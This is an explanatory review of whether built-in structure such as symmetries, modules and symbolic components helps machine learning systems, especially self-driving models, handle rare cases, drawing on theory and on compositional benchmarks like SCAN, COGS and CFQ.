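# Does built-in structure improve model behavior in rare, high-stakes situations?

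## What built-in structure is, and why rare cases are a separate question

Built-in structure is any constraint or component that designers put into a machine learning system by hand, rather than having the system learn it from data. These systems learn most of their behavior. Engineers choose a model with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. But designers still decide how the parts of the model connect, which calculations run as ordinary code, and, in a car, what happens to an output before it reaches the brakes.

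People who favor more structure often argue that it could help in rare situations. Driving logs, for example, contain many hours of lane-keeping but almost no cases of a sofa falling off a truck, and hand-built knowledge might fill that gap. Skeptics respond that for decades, bigger models and more data have outperformed hand-built knowledge. Both sides have good examples, but the examples are often of different things.

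Many solutions fit any finite set of examples equally well, and an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of them. Structure is one source of such bias. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) describe a trade-off in which the learner gives up flexibility and needs fewer examples, but performs worse if the bias doesn't match the problem. For example, a learner that can fit only straight lines needs just a handful of points when the true relationship is a line, but it will fit a curve poorly even with a million points.

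### Where the structure sits

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ways of adding prior knowledge to learning systems and sorted them by where the knowledge enters, from the training data to a check on the finished model's outputs. For rare cases, it is more useful to sort them by where the structure sits in the running system.

Built-in structure can be part of a network's architecture. A convolutional network, for many years the standard design for images, slides one small filter across the whole picture and uses the same weights everywhere. This built-in symmetry means the network doesn't have to learn separately what a pedestrian looks like on the left and on the right. Architecture also includes the division into modules. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) recount in *WOD-E2E* that driving systems traditionally had separate parts for perception, prediction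 and planning, whereas newer "end-to-end" designs go straight from sensor data to driving actions.

A symbolic component is a part of a system that uses explicit rules, programs or equations that people can read. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy task in which a network reads two handwritten digits and a logic program adds them. Because the addition is programmed rather than learned, it works for pairs of digits that never occurred together in training, though the network can still misread a digit.

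Sometimes an equation replaces something a network would otherwise learn. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) took the steering and acceleration described in driving models' written reasoning and computed the car's path with a kinematic model, a set of equations for how a vehicle moves. Where the written plan and the driving model's own path disagreed, the computed path was typically better. Designers can also add a penalty during training whenever the network's predictions violate a physical law, an approach that von Rueden and colleagues found often in their survey. The penalty strongly discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

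Last, a rule layer is a set of hand-written checks around a trained model that block or correct its outputs before they take effect, such as a check that rejects a planned path through an occupied lane. The borders between these four places are not sharp, but the choice among them matters. A convolution shapes everything the network learns, including its response to scenes nobody imagined, while a rule layer acts only when its conditions apply, so someone must have written conditions that cover the case.

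### An old dispute

The classic argument that neural networks need built-in structure comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. A person who had memorized an enormous phrase book would lack it, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. A person who knows the grammar has it, because if "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase, then both orders are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks offer no such explanation, since one can build a network that handles one sentence and fails on the other. They accepted that a network could behave systematically, for instance by implementing a symbol system,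 but in that case the symbol system would explain the behavior.

One reply is that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who imagined a machine computing over words like "John", "Mary" and "loves" and concluded that having combinable parts does not entail being able to form every variant. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, agree but note that a designer would have to add special restrictions to a symbolic system to prevent it from forming some variants. The claim is therefore about what symbolic systems do by default, which is a matter of inductive bias.

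The other reply is that networks have improved. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks do much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they couldn't. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and image generators can put a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. They list statistically rare combinations among the remaining weak spots of models that handle images.

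Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small network on miniature languages, in which made-up words stand for colored discs or for operations such as "repeat three times", and described it as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the network and were unconvinced. On 100 randomly generated test phrases, each tried with every assignment of words to colors, it was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. They did not test people on the new phrases, and results from a small network built for one task are weak evidence about the large models of 2026. But some of the phrases it failed on closely resembled phrases it had handled well, which is the kind of failure that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn.

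The classic case against hand-built knowledge is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the history of AI as a repeating cycle. Researchers build their own understanding into a system, and it helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, search and learning with far more computation. This happened in chess in 1997 and in Go about twenty years later, as well as in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper while researchers plan as if it didn't. He grants that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he also lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, and he doesn't reconcile the two points.

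The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in connection with a lecture Sutton gave in May that he considers today's language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. According to The Decoder, he objects that they get their knowledge at design time instead of from their own experience.

Sutton's evidence is limited for rare cases because his examples are contests and benchmarks, where overall performance decides who wins. In Go, a program can also generate an unlimited supply of unusual positions by playing itself. Rogers (2026), in slides on the "bitter lesson" and language models, objects that the analogy with games, "where information is free", fits language poorly because more computation can't supply missing facts. Without a simulator good enough to trust, driving is closer to language than to Go in this respect.

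### Three kinds of rarity

The term "long tail" usually refers to the many kinds of cases that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of all cases. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that people in their field used the term without defining it clearly. The term is unclear partly because it covers at least three different problems.

A self-driving car nearing a junction as a cyclist approaches from the right could face three kinds of rare case. The cyclist might be on a penny-farthing, when the training data contain only three of them. The difficulty is then a single item that the system has seldom seen. Or the cyclist might be riding an ordinary bicycle against the traffic, through road works, at night. The system has seen each of these in training but never all together, and behaving correctly on such new combinations of familiar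 parts is called compositional generalization. Or the cyclist might be riding an ordinary bicycle on an ordinary afternoon, but coming downhill at 70 km/h when the fastest cyclist in the data did 40 km/h. The system then has to extrapolate, which means predicting for values beyond the range seen in training.

Structure helps differently in each case. An equation of motion works as well at 70 km/h as at 40, provided the same physics applies. Separate modules for road works and cyclists give the system a fair chance of handling the night-time scene. That chance depends on coverage (how much of the space of parts and combinations the training data contain), and formal results make this dependence precise. Neither kind of structure helps much with the penny-farthing, where someone has to supply the fact or collect more examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly attribute systematicity to syntax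 and liken learning vocabulary to learning a phrase book, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing what to call a deciduous conifer. Their argument supports using structure to handle combinations, but gives no reason to expect it to help with isolated facts.

The small network that Goodale and Mascarenhas examined shows how separate these abilities can be. Its training included rules for repeating an item two to eight times. It could learn such rules for new items, though less accurately as the output grew longer, but it could not learn to repeat an item once or nine times. When they trained a new version without any rule of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat an item four times either, even though four is well within the range of the training data.

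Real scenes mix the three, and rare cases are not always hard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that some rare cases are easy even for a system that was not exposed to them during development, while others, like a pedestrian almost hidden from view, may be too hard for any single sensor to detect.

### What an average leaves out

Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched driving logs covering 6,391,012 miles for rare, or "long-tail", scenes. They used automatic criteria to select 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then kept roughly 30% of those miles, leaving about 0.03% of the total.

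Take the more generous 0.1%, and suppose a system errs on 1% of ordinary cases and 40% of rare ones. Its overall error rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 1.039%.

Suppose a redesign halves the error on rare cases, to 20%. The overall error rate falls to 1.019%, a drop of only 0.02 percentage points, even though the model is much better in the situations most likely to kill someone. Another team could reach the same overall rate by cutting the ordinary error from 1% to 0.98% without improving the rare cases at all.

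Popular test sets add to the problem. Wagner and colleagues found that driving straight and regular turns account for about 90% of maneuvers in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which planners scored well on the same dataset by simply continuing the car's past motion, without using any camera images.

Training has a similar imbalance. At each step, the algorithm uses a batch of examples to estimate which way to adjust the network. Liu and Feng consider the case where ordinary miles add only noise to that estimate, and the noise averages to zero. Under a further independence assumption, they prove that the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the rare events were counted, where ρ is the share of rare events. If rare events make up 0.1% of the examples, the variance is at least a thousand times larger. The premise about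 ordinary miles is strong, since a network surely learns something about safe driving from them. The result also doesn't by itself support built-in structure, since the first remedy Liu and Feng propose is to train on the rare events alone.

### The extra gain on rare cases

A fair test of structure therefore needs two numbers, one for rare cases and one for ordinary cases. The extra gain on rare cases is the improvement a change brings on rare cases minus the improvement it brings on ordinary cases:

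extra gain = (rare error before − rare error after) − (ordinary error before − ordinary error after).

In the example above, halving the rare error alone gives an extra gain of 20 points, while lowering both errors by half a point gives an extra gain of zero. The second change also improves the model, but more data or a larger network might have done as much. Built-in structure is claimed to help specifically where data are scarce. If so, the benefit should be concentrated in the rare cases, and a study that reports only those cases can't show whether it is.

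Researchers in image recognition faced the same problem. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions, comparing accuracy on a standard test set with accuracy on images from other sources. They give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the other images, and a second that scores 90% and 76%. Switching to the second model adds ten points on the standard set but only one on the other images, so the gain on the other images is nine points smaller.

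Their own measure, "effective robustness", is a refinement of this subtraction. They fit a trend through ordinary models, relating standard accuracy to shifted accuracy, and credit a model only with the amount by which it beats the trend:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the standard and shifted sets, β is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts, and ρ now stands for robustness. Different architectures added little beyond what their higher standard accuracy predicted. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, and even that didn't always help. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix rare cases through wiring. Then again, most of the shifted photographs were not rare hazards, and these were general image classifiers, with no structure aimed at new combinations.

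The trend line also addresses a weakness of plain subtraction. If a change halves both errors in the earlier example, from 1% to 0.5% and from 40% to 20%, the extra gain is 19.5 points, even though both errors fell by the same proportion. Results in points therefore need checking against ratios, or against a baseline of other models where one exists.

A model can also show a positive extra gain while losing accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested networks that had been trained against deliberately disturbed images, and these beat the trend by 6.7 points on average on a test of neighboring video frames. Yet for one common architecture, models with that training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hard frames than the same model without it, and they had lost even more on the easy frames. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) concludes that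 a good model needs both effective robustness and high absolute accuracy on the shifted data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) identifies another problem, which is that the original measure relies on a single ordinary test set. Comparisons between structured and purely learned systems have the same problem whenever the two were trained on different data, because a case that is rare for one may be common for the other.

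## Theory: when structure should help with cases missing from training

Training data alone can't determine what a learner should do in cases missing from the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with an example in which someone guesses on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the previous bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories. Any guessing method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Its average error across all eight is therefore one half, whether it predicts more of the same or the opposite.

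The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, generalizes the point. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner's accuracy on examples outside its training set is 50%, so any gain from an inductive bias on some problems comes with an equal loss on others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with an entry for every possible target function. In effect, a learner does well to the extent that its inductive bias matches the targets that actually occur, so built-in structure helps only where it fits those targets.

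One general preference for simple solutions can serve many problems, although people sometimes take the theorem to mean that every problem needs its own custom-built learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorem's average gives every possible world the same probability, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real data are highly compressible, while random data almost never are (at most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits). They rearranged tables of airline delays and other data into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that the networks generalized.

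That still doesn't determine which simple solution a network will learn. *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Wilson and Frank, 2023) describes an experiment in which small networks trained on only four nine-letter strings, such as "aaaabaaaa", for which the correct output was "b". Three rules fit all four strings: output the middle letter, output the fifth letter, or output the letter that occurs least often. Wilson and Frank trained 100 networks of each design and tested them on strings where the rules give different outputs. Of the transformers, the design used in today's language models, 79 followed the least-often rule on every test string, while 84 of the convolutional networks followed the fifth-letter rule on every test string. No network of either design consistently output the middle letter. Because the training data were the same, the difference between the designs in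 the missing cases came from their architecture.

### What a symmetry saves, and what a wrong one costs

Theory gives its most precise figures for symmetries. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied a method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. Suppose the right answer stays the same under a finite set of transformations, such as the four quarter turns of an image, and the method respects this. The error then shrinks in proportion to

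(σ²V / (|G| × n))^(s / (s + d/2)),

where n is the number of examples, |G| the number of transformations, σ² the noise, V the volume of the input space, d its dimension and s the smoothness of the target. Since |G| multiplies n, 1,000 examples with a four-fold symmetry do the work of 4,000. Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, can also lower d, and then each additional example reduces the error faster.

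This saving applies to ordinary cases as well as rare ones. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, separately for rare and ordinary cases, a four-fold saving halves both errors. A symmetry helps more with a rare case when it maps that case onto a common one. If cyclists in the driving logs nearly always approach from the right, a network that treats mirror images alike can apply what it learned from them to the rare cyclist who approaches from the left.

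Building in mirror symmetry can also be dangerous, because a mirrored road has the traffic on the wrong side. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculated the minimum error that such mistakes cause. A network that treats a group of inputs as the same can give only one answer for the whole group, so at best it gives the answer that is right most often and gets the rest wrong. Adding up those errors over all groups gives the minimum error, which more data can't reduce.

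Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network whose output stays the same when an image is reflected or rotated by quarter turns. Such a network can hardly distinguish a 6 from a 9, because an upside-down 9 looks almost like a 6. It recognized 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, while an ordinary network recognized 95% and 96%. The first network's overall accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above the predicted ceiling of 90%. The researchers suspect this is because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts.

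The error floor can be much higher for rare cases than for the data overall. Suppose 6s make up 10% of the data and 9s only 0.1%, and the network must give the same answer for both. Its best answer is always "6", which gets every 9 wrong but may raise overall error by only 0.1 percentage points.

Still, a slightly wrong symmetry can be worth having when data are scarce. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, compared two linear models of signals made of d numbers arranged in a ring. One model estimates all d² weights freely. The other assumes that shifting the input simply shifts the output, which leaves d weights. If ε is the size of the part of the true relationship that breaks the symmetry, the errors are roughly

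symmetric model: ε² + σ²d/n

free model: σ²d²/n.

The symmetric model never gets below ε². The free model has no floor, but it starts out much worse. The two are equal at

n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

With d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a crossover at 3,300 examples, and in simulations it came at about 3,357. With ε = 0.4, the predicted crossover falls to 206 examples, compared with 224 in simulations. Partly enforcing the symmetry was never the best choice unless the violation had a pattern of its own. These results favor structure when examples are few, unless the violations are concentrated in the rare cases, as they are with the rare 9s.

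The data saving has been harder to measure in trained networks. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to classify points on a ring divided into alternating "petals". Some networks averaged their outputs over rotated copies of each point. With the wrong rotation angles, these networks did worse than networks with no constraint, which Adly considers the most reliable finding. With the right angles, theory predicts that doubling the number of rotations halves the data needed relative to an unconstrained network, a slope of 1. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28, but the more cautious confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 1.72, so the study can't rule out a slope of zero.

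Designers can build a symmetry into a network's architecture, or they can use data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of its examples. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide. A transformer with built-in rotation, translation and reflection symmetry needed fewer distinct examples, but an ordinary one trained with augmentation did as well after enough passes over the data. When both used the same nominal amount of computation, the one with built-in symmetry did better at every amount tested.

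In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained plain transformers on augmented 3D shapes. The networks generalized to larger rotations, shifts and rescalings than they had trained on, but struggled to learn symmetries that distort angles. Much of the data saving therefore comes from someone knowing the right symmetry, whether or not they build it into the architecture.

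### Counting parts and combinations

New combinations offer a potentially much larger saving than symmetries do. Suppose a scene consists of five different parts from a list of 100, in any order. The number of possible scenes is

100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520.

A million random scenes show only about 1.3% of the possible combinations of parts. A learner that memorizes whole combinations has no data on the rest. But each part appears in one scene out of 20, or about 50,000 times in the million. If the right response depends on each part separately, and the learner separates the parts, it has ample data even for combinations it has never seen.

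The parts of a real situation interact. For example, a wet road changes how a car should brake for a cyclist ahead. The following table shows how quickly the data become sparse as the response depends on more parts at once.

| The response depends on | Possible groups | Average appearances in a million scenes |
|---|---:|---:|
| single parts | 100 | 50,000 |
| pairs | 4,950 | about 2,020 |
| groups of three | 161,700 | about 62 |
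| groups of four | 3,921,225 | about 1.3 |
| all five | 75,287,520 | about 0.013 |

A learner sees plenty of examples of pairs of parts, and even of groups of three, but about 28% of groups of four never appear in training. A modular design therefore assumes that most interactions involve only a few parts.

The example also favors structure by assuming that all parts are equally common. A rare part, such as the penny-farthing, might turn up in only one scene out of 200,000. The learner would then see it just five times in the million scenes, however well it separates that part from the others.

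### What pattern matching can reach

Networks without built-in modules can also recombine what they saw in training, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) works out the limits of one way of doing so. Suppose Carol is both Ada's employer and Ben's landlord, but the training data don't include this fact. They do show that "birthplace of Ada's employer" and "birthplace of Ben's landlord" have the same answer. If they also include the answer to "age of Ada's employer", the network can swap one phrase for the other and infer the age of Ben's landlord.

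Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the training data and the outputs agree in every context they share. An input lies within coverage, in this stricter technical sense, if a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments connects it to a training example. According to the coverage principle, if a learner generalizes only through such swaps, the training data do not constrain its output for any input outside coverage.

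This is close to true by definition. What needs testing is whether networks behave this way, so Chang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks from scratch on two-step problems:

output = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

Both steps were random lookup tables over a set of symbols. With 50 symbols, accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, one in 50, however long training went on. Within coverage, accuracy depended on the strength of the evidence. Five thousand examples were enough to connect every test input built from familiar steps through single shared contexts, but the networks learned slowly from so little evidence. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models perform poorly on the long tail. A rare combination can be within coverage but have too few shared contexts for the model to handle it reliably.

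The amount of data needed grows quickly. For n symbols, a pattern matcher needs on the order of

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

examples to handle all new combinations of familiar steps. That is quadratic in n when one shared context suffices, and the exponent rises toward 2.5 when the learner requires more. In a later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), they proved that this amount is also sufficient, apart from logarithmic factors. Their networks showed an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required about 4.8 times as many examples. Pattern matching is still cheaper than seeing everything, since the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. Making the network about 20 times larger, up to 1.5 billion parameters, didn't change the exponent, although even the largest of these networks was small by current standards.

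Tasks where one variable matters in two places were harder still. Fog, for example, hides the cyclist and also makes a longer following distance necessary. On an artificial task of this kind, the networks failed under normal training even when the data included about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Training them to write out the intermediate step first reduced the data they needed, but didn't fully solve the problem.

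This argument assumes that the learner can generalize only by swapping fragments. Chang and colleagues used random tables to remove the alternatives, but they list two ways past the limit of coverage in real tasks. A function can have a property that holds for all inputs, as addition does when a + b = b + a. The same operation can also recur in several places, so a model that learns it once can use it in all of them. An equation for braking distance is a similar regularity, because it gives an answer for any pairing of speed and road surface, including pairings missing from the data. Designers can build such regularities in, and large models may learn some of them. We can't tell from the coverage principle how much today's models depend on pattern matching.

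### When familiar parts recombine correctly

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what would guarantee success. They considered outputs of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each function φ handles one part and C combines the results. In their running example, each φ draws one small shape and C lays the shapes over one another to make a picture.

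The first condition, compositional support, is that training must include every value of each part that appears in the test, but it need not include every combination. The second, sufficient support, is that the training data must vary enough to reveal what each part contributes. If one shape always covers the same half of another, no amount of data will show the hidden half. Under these conditions, and some technical ones about smoothness and a known starting point, a model that matches the training data and uses the correct C is also right on every new combination.

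One experiment compared a plain network with one that had the compositional form built in. Both were trained on pictures in which one shape varied freely while the other stayed fixed. Accuracy was measured with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On familiar combinations, the plain network scored 0.948 and the structured one 0.957. Over the full range of combinations, the plain network fell to −0.500 while the structured one stayed at 0.951. This is close to an ideal example of an extra gain on rare cases, because the structure made almost no difference on familiar combinations and a large one elsewhere. But when the training pictures came from random combinations across the whole range, the plain network scored 0.931 overall, so better coverage removed most of the need for structure.

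The designers also gave the structured network a lot of help by supplying the position, size, shape and color of each object as separate inputs and building in the correct way to combine them. Designers of self-driving cars can't supply a correct formula for combining road works, darkness and a cyclist riding against the traffic.

A dataset can contain every part thousands of times and still leave some combinations undetermined, even for a learner with the right structure, if the parts fall into isolated groups. For example, stopping distance might be the sum of a vehicle effect and a surface effect, and the data might show cars only on dry and wet roads and trucks only on snow and ice. Adding 10 meters to the truck effect and subtracting 10 meters from the snow and ice effects would leave the model's fit to the training data unchanged, but would shorten its prediction for a car on snow by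 10 meters. A few accurate measurements of a truck on a wet road would remove the ambiguity, because they link the two groups. The requirement that the data link all the parts in this way is called connected support.

Ordinary networks may need more than this minimum. Wilson and Frank tested several designs on simple commands that combine an action with a modifier. All of them handled new pairings consistently only if training had shown the action with other modifiers. Training on the action alone wasn't enough, even though the bare commands connect it to all the other actions. Redhardt and colleagues found in 2025 that plain networks can also acquire compositional behavior through scale when training covers the combinations well enough.

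Giving a learner inputs already separated into parts doesn't guarantee success either. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) presents a theory of how kernel models, which learn on top of a fixed representation, handle such inputs. On a new input, these models can only add up values for the parts and groups of parts they saw in training. They can't learn from "A matches B" and "B matches C" that A matches C, because that requires chaining inferences rather than adding values. Even where a sum would work, part of the right answer may become tied to the particular combinations in the training data, and that part is then missing for new combinations.

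### Rare cases that share nothing with others

Everything so far assumes that a rare case has something in common with more familiar ones. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) examines what happens when it doesn't. In his model, the data contain a few common types of case and many rare ones, and knowing the right answer for one type reveals nothing about another. Feldman defines a learner as memorizing an example to the extent that it gets the example right when trained on it but wrong when trained only on the other examples.

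It might seem sensible to ignore a type that occurs only once in training, since it could be a fluke. Feldman proved that in a long-tailed population this is costly. In simplified form,

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × m,

where m is the number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong even though they were in its training data, and τ₁ is how often a type seen once is likely to occur in future. Each such type is individually negligible, with τ₁ on the order of one over the number of examples. But there may be thousands of them, and the learner can't tell in advance which will come up again. Low error therefore requires memorizing them, and later tests of how well language models recall rare facts bear on the same problem. Modules and symmetries can't help here, because Feldman's assumptions leave no shared regularity for them to exploit.

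Memorization does nothing for types that never appeared in training at all. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance of meeting one:

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of examples.

If 800 types occur exactly once in 10,000 training examples, the chance that a new example belongs to a type missing from training is about 8%. This is because if we remove one example at random, its type will be missing from the remaining 9,999 only if the example was one of those 800. A related estimate uses the types seen twice. If there are 300 of those, the 800 once-seen types together will account for about 2 × 300 / 10,000, or 6%, of future cases. A learner that didn't memorize them could lose up to six percentage points of accuracy.

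The estimate assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, so it doesn't account for new kinds of vehicle or changed traffic rules. It also depends on what counts as a type, even when the data are the same. If each combination of five parts is a type in the million scenes, nearly every combination in the data occurs exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next scene is new is about 98.7%. If the types are the 100 parts, none is rare and the estimated chance of a new one is practically zero.

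Testing is needed to determine which description fits a real hazard, because no theorem settles it. A sofa falling off a truck might be a new combination of familiar parts, such as a large object, a moving vehicle and a blocked lane. If sofas tumble and slide in ways that nothing else in the data does, it is closer to one of Feldman's isolated types. If its speed is what makes it unusual, the problem is extrapolation. The answer depends on physics, traffic and which parts the system can tell apart.

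## Language benchmarks that test new combinations of familiar words and rules

A researcher who invents a small language knows every word and rule in it, whereas nobody can list all the parts of a traffic scene. The researcher can therefore train a model on some combinations of words and rules and test it on combinations left out of the training data. SCAN, COGS and CFQ are widely used tests of this kind. All three test semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression such as a list of actions or a database query. Each also has an ordinary test with the same mix of sentences as the training data, so researchers can compare accuracy on new combinations with accuracy on familiar ones.

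### How the tests are built

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the oldest of the three benchmarks. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and the model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, which means turning left and then jumping. In one version, training includes all the commands built from "walk", "run" and "look", such as "walk twice", but "jump" occurs only by itself. The model is then tested on commands like "jump twice", for which the right answer is JUMP JUMP. In another version, the training commands take up to 22 actions and the test commands take 24 to 48.

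*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a much larger fragment of English. The learner has to translate each sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. The word "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, "A hedgehog ate the cake", where it is the subject, but the test has sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. COGS tests 21 such differences between training and test sentences. Eighteen of them combine a familiar word with a familiar sentence structure in a new way, and the other three require a new structure. For example, phrases like "on the plate" describe only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase describes the subject.

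CFQ has about 239,000 questions, mostly about films, which the learner translates into database queries. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, didn't choose the gaps by hand. They recorded which rules generated each question, and called the individual rules atoms and their combinations compounds. If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" has familiar atoms in new compounds. An algorithm then divided the questions between training and test so that the atoms were about equally common in both, while the compounds differed as much as possible. The measure of difference is

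divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1 − α),

where pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in training and qₖ its share in the test. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with nothing in common give 1.

Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds, so that the compound divergence depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose there are only two compounds, and one of them makes up 90% of the test. The divergence is 0.15 if that compound makes up 10% of the training data, 0.30 if it makes up 1%, and 0.87 if it is absent. The hardest CFQ splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of only 0.02. CFQ, like the other two tests, therefore measures performance on combinations that are mostly missing from training more than on combinations that are merely uncommon.

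### The collapse on held-out combinations

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on SCAN. The COGS and CFQ teams tested both recurrent networks and transformers. The table shows the best scores for SCAN and the range across designs for COGS and CFQ.

| Test | Familiar combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---:|---:|
| SCAN, new commands with "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% |
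| SCAN, longer action sequences | 99.8% | 20.8% |
| COGS | 96–99% | 16–35% |
| CFQ | 97–99% | 15–19% |

When Lake and Baroni trained a network on a random 4% of SCAN's commands, it got about 93% of the remaining commands right, so the networks hadn't simply memorized their training data. But a random sample shows every word in many settings, whereas "jump" had appeared in only one. When they held out "turn left" instead, accuracy on the new commands reached 90%, probably because the left-turn action also occurs in commands like "walk left". Even then, one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

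Training on 8 different composed commands with "jump" raised accuracy on the rest to 38%. Accuracy was 78% with 16 commands and 88% with 32. This fits the coverage principle, since each added command gives "jump" more contexts in common with the other verbs. Lake and Baroni note that a system working by rules would not need these examples.

On COGS, models had more trouble with sentence structure than with vocabulary. Kim and Linzen found accuracy at or near zero in all three cases that required a new structure. Raising the number of training examples for each key word from 1 to 100 helped only in the cases that put a familiar word into a familiar structure. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. They concluded that better scores would require a stronger built-in bias toward structure.

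On CFQ, differences in compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, far more than differences in length did. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls with divergence for networks designed specifically for compositional generalization. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name, the best network ignored "female". All three tests score this the same as a nonsensical answer. In a vehicle, dropping one condition from an instruction could be harmless or fatal, and these benchmarks don't measure the difference.

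### A parser with rules built in

By 2020, several systems had used symbolic components to reach 100% on the hard versions of SCAN. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which a neural network operates a small hand-built machine instead of writing the whole answer directly. The machine has seven instructions, including reading the next word, replacing words with actions, and joining sequences. It keeps unfinished work on a stack, a list where the most recent item comes off first, and partial results in a separate memory.

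Take the command "jump around right", which means turning right and jumping, four times in a row. The network first has the machine read "jump" and replace it with JUMP. The machine then reads "around", which stays on the stack for the moment, and replaces "right" with RTURN, which goes into memory. It now holds three items, numbered from zero:

0: JUMP, 1: around, 2: RTURN.

Next, the network issues a joining instruction with the numbers 2 and 0, which puts RTURN JUMP into memory and leaves "around" on the stack. Repeating RTURN JUMP four times completes the translation. At each step the network receives only the next word, the top of the stack and the memory, so the rest of a long command can't interfere.

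To handle "jump", the system also has to treat it like "walk". Chen and colleagues compared the sequences of instructions that produced correct answers in training. If two commands required the same instructions except for the action that replaced one word, the system put the two words in the same category. It then applied what it had learned about "walk" to "jump".

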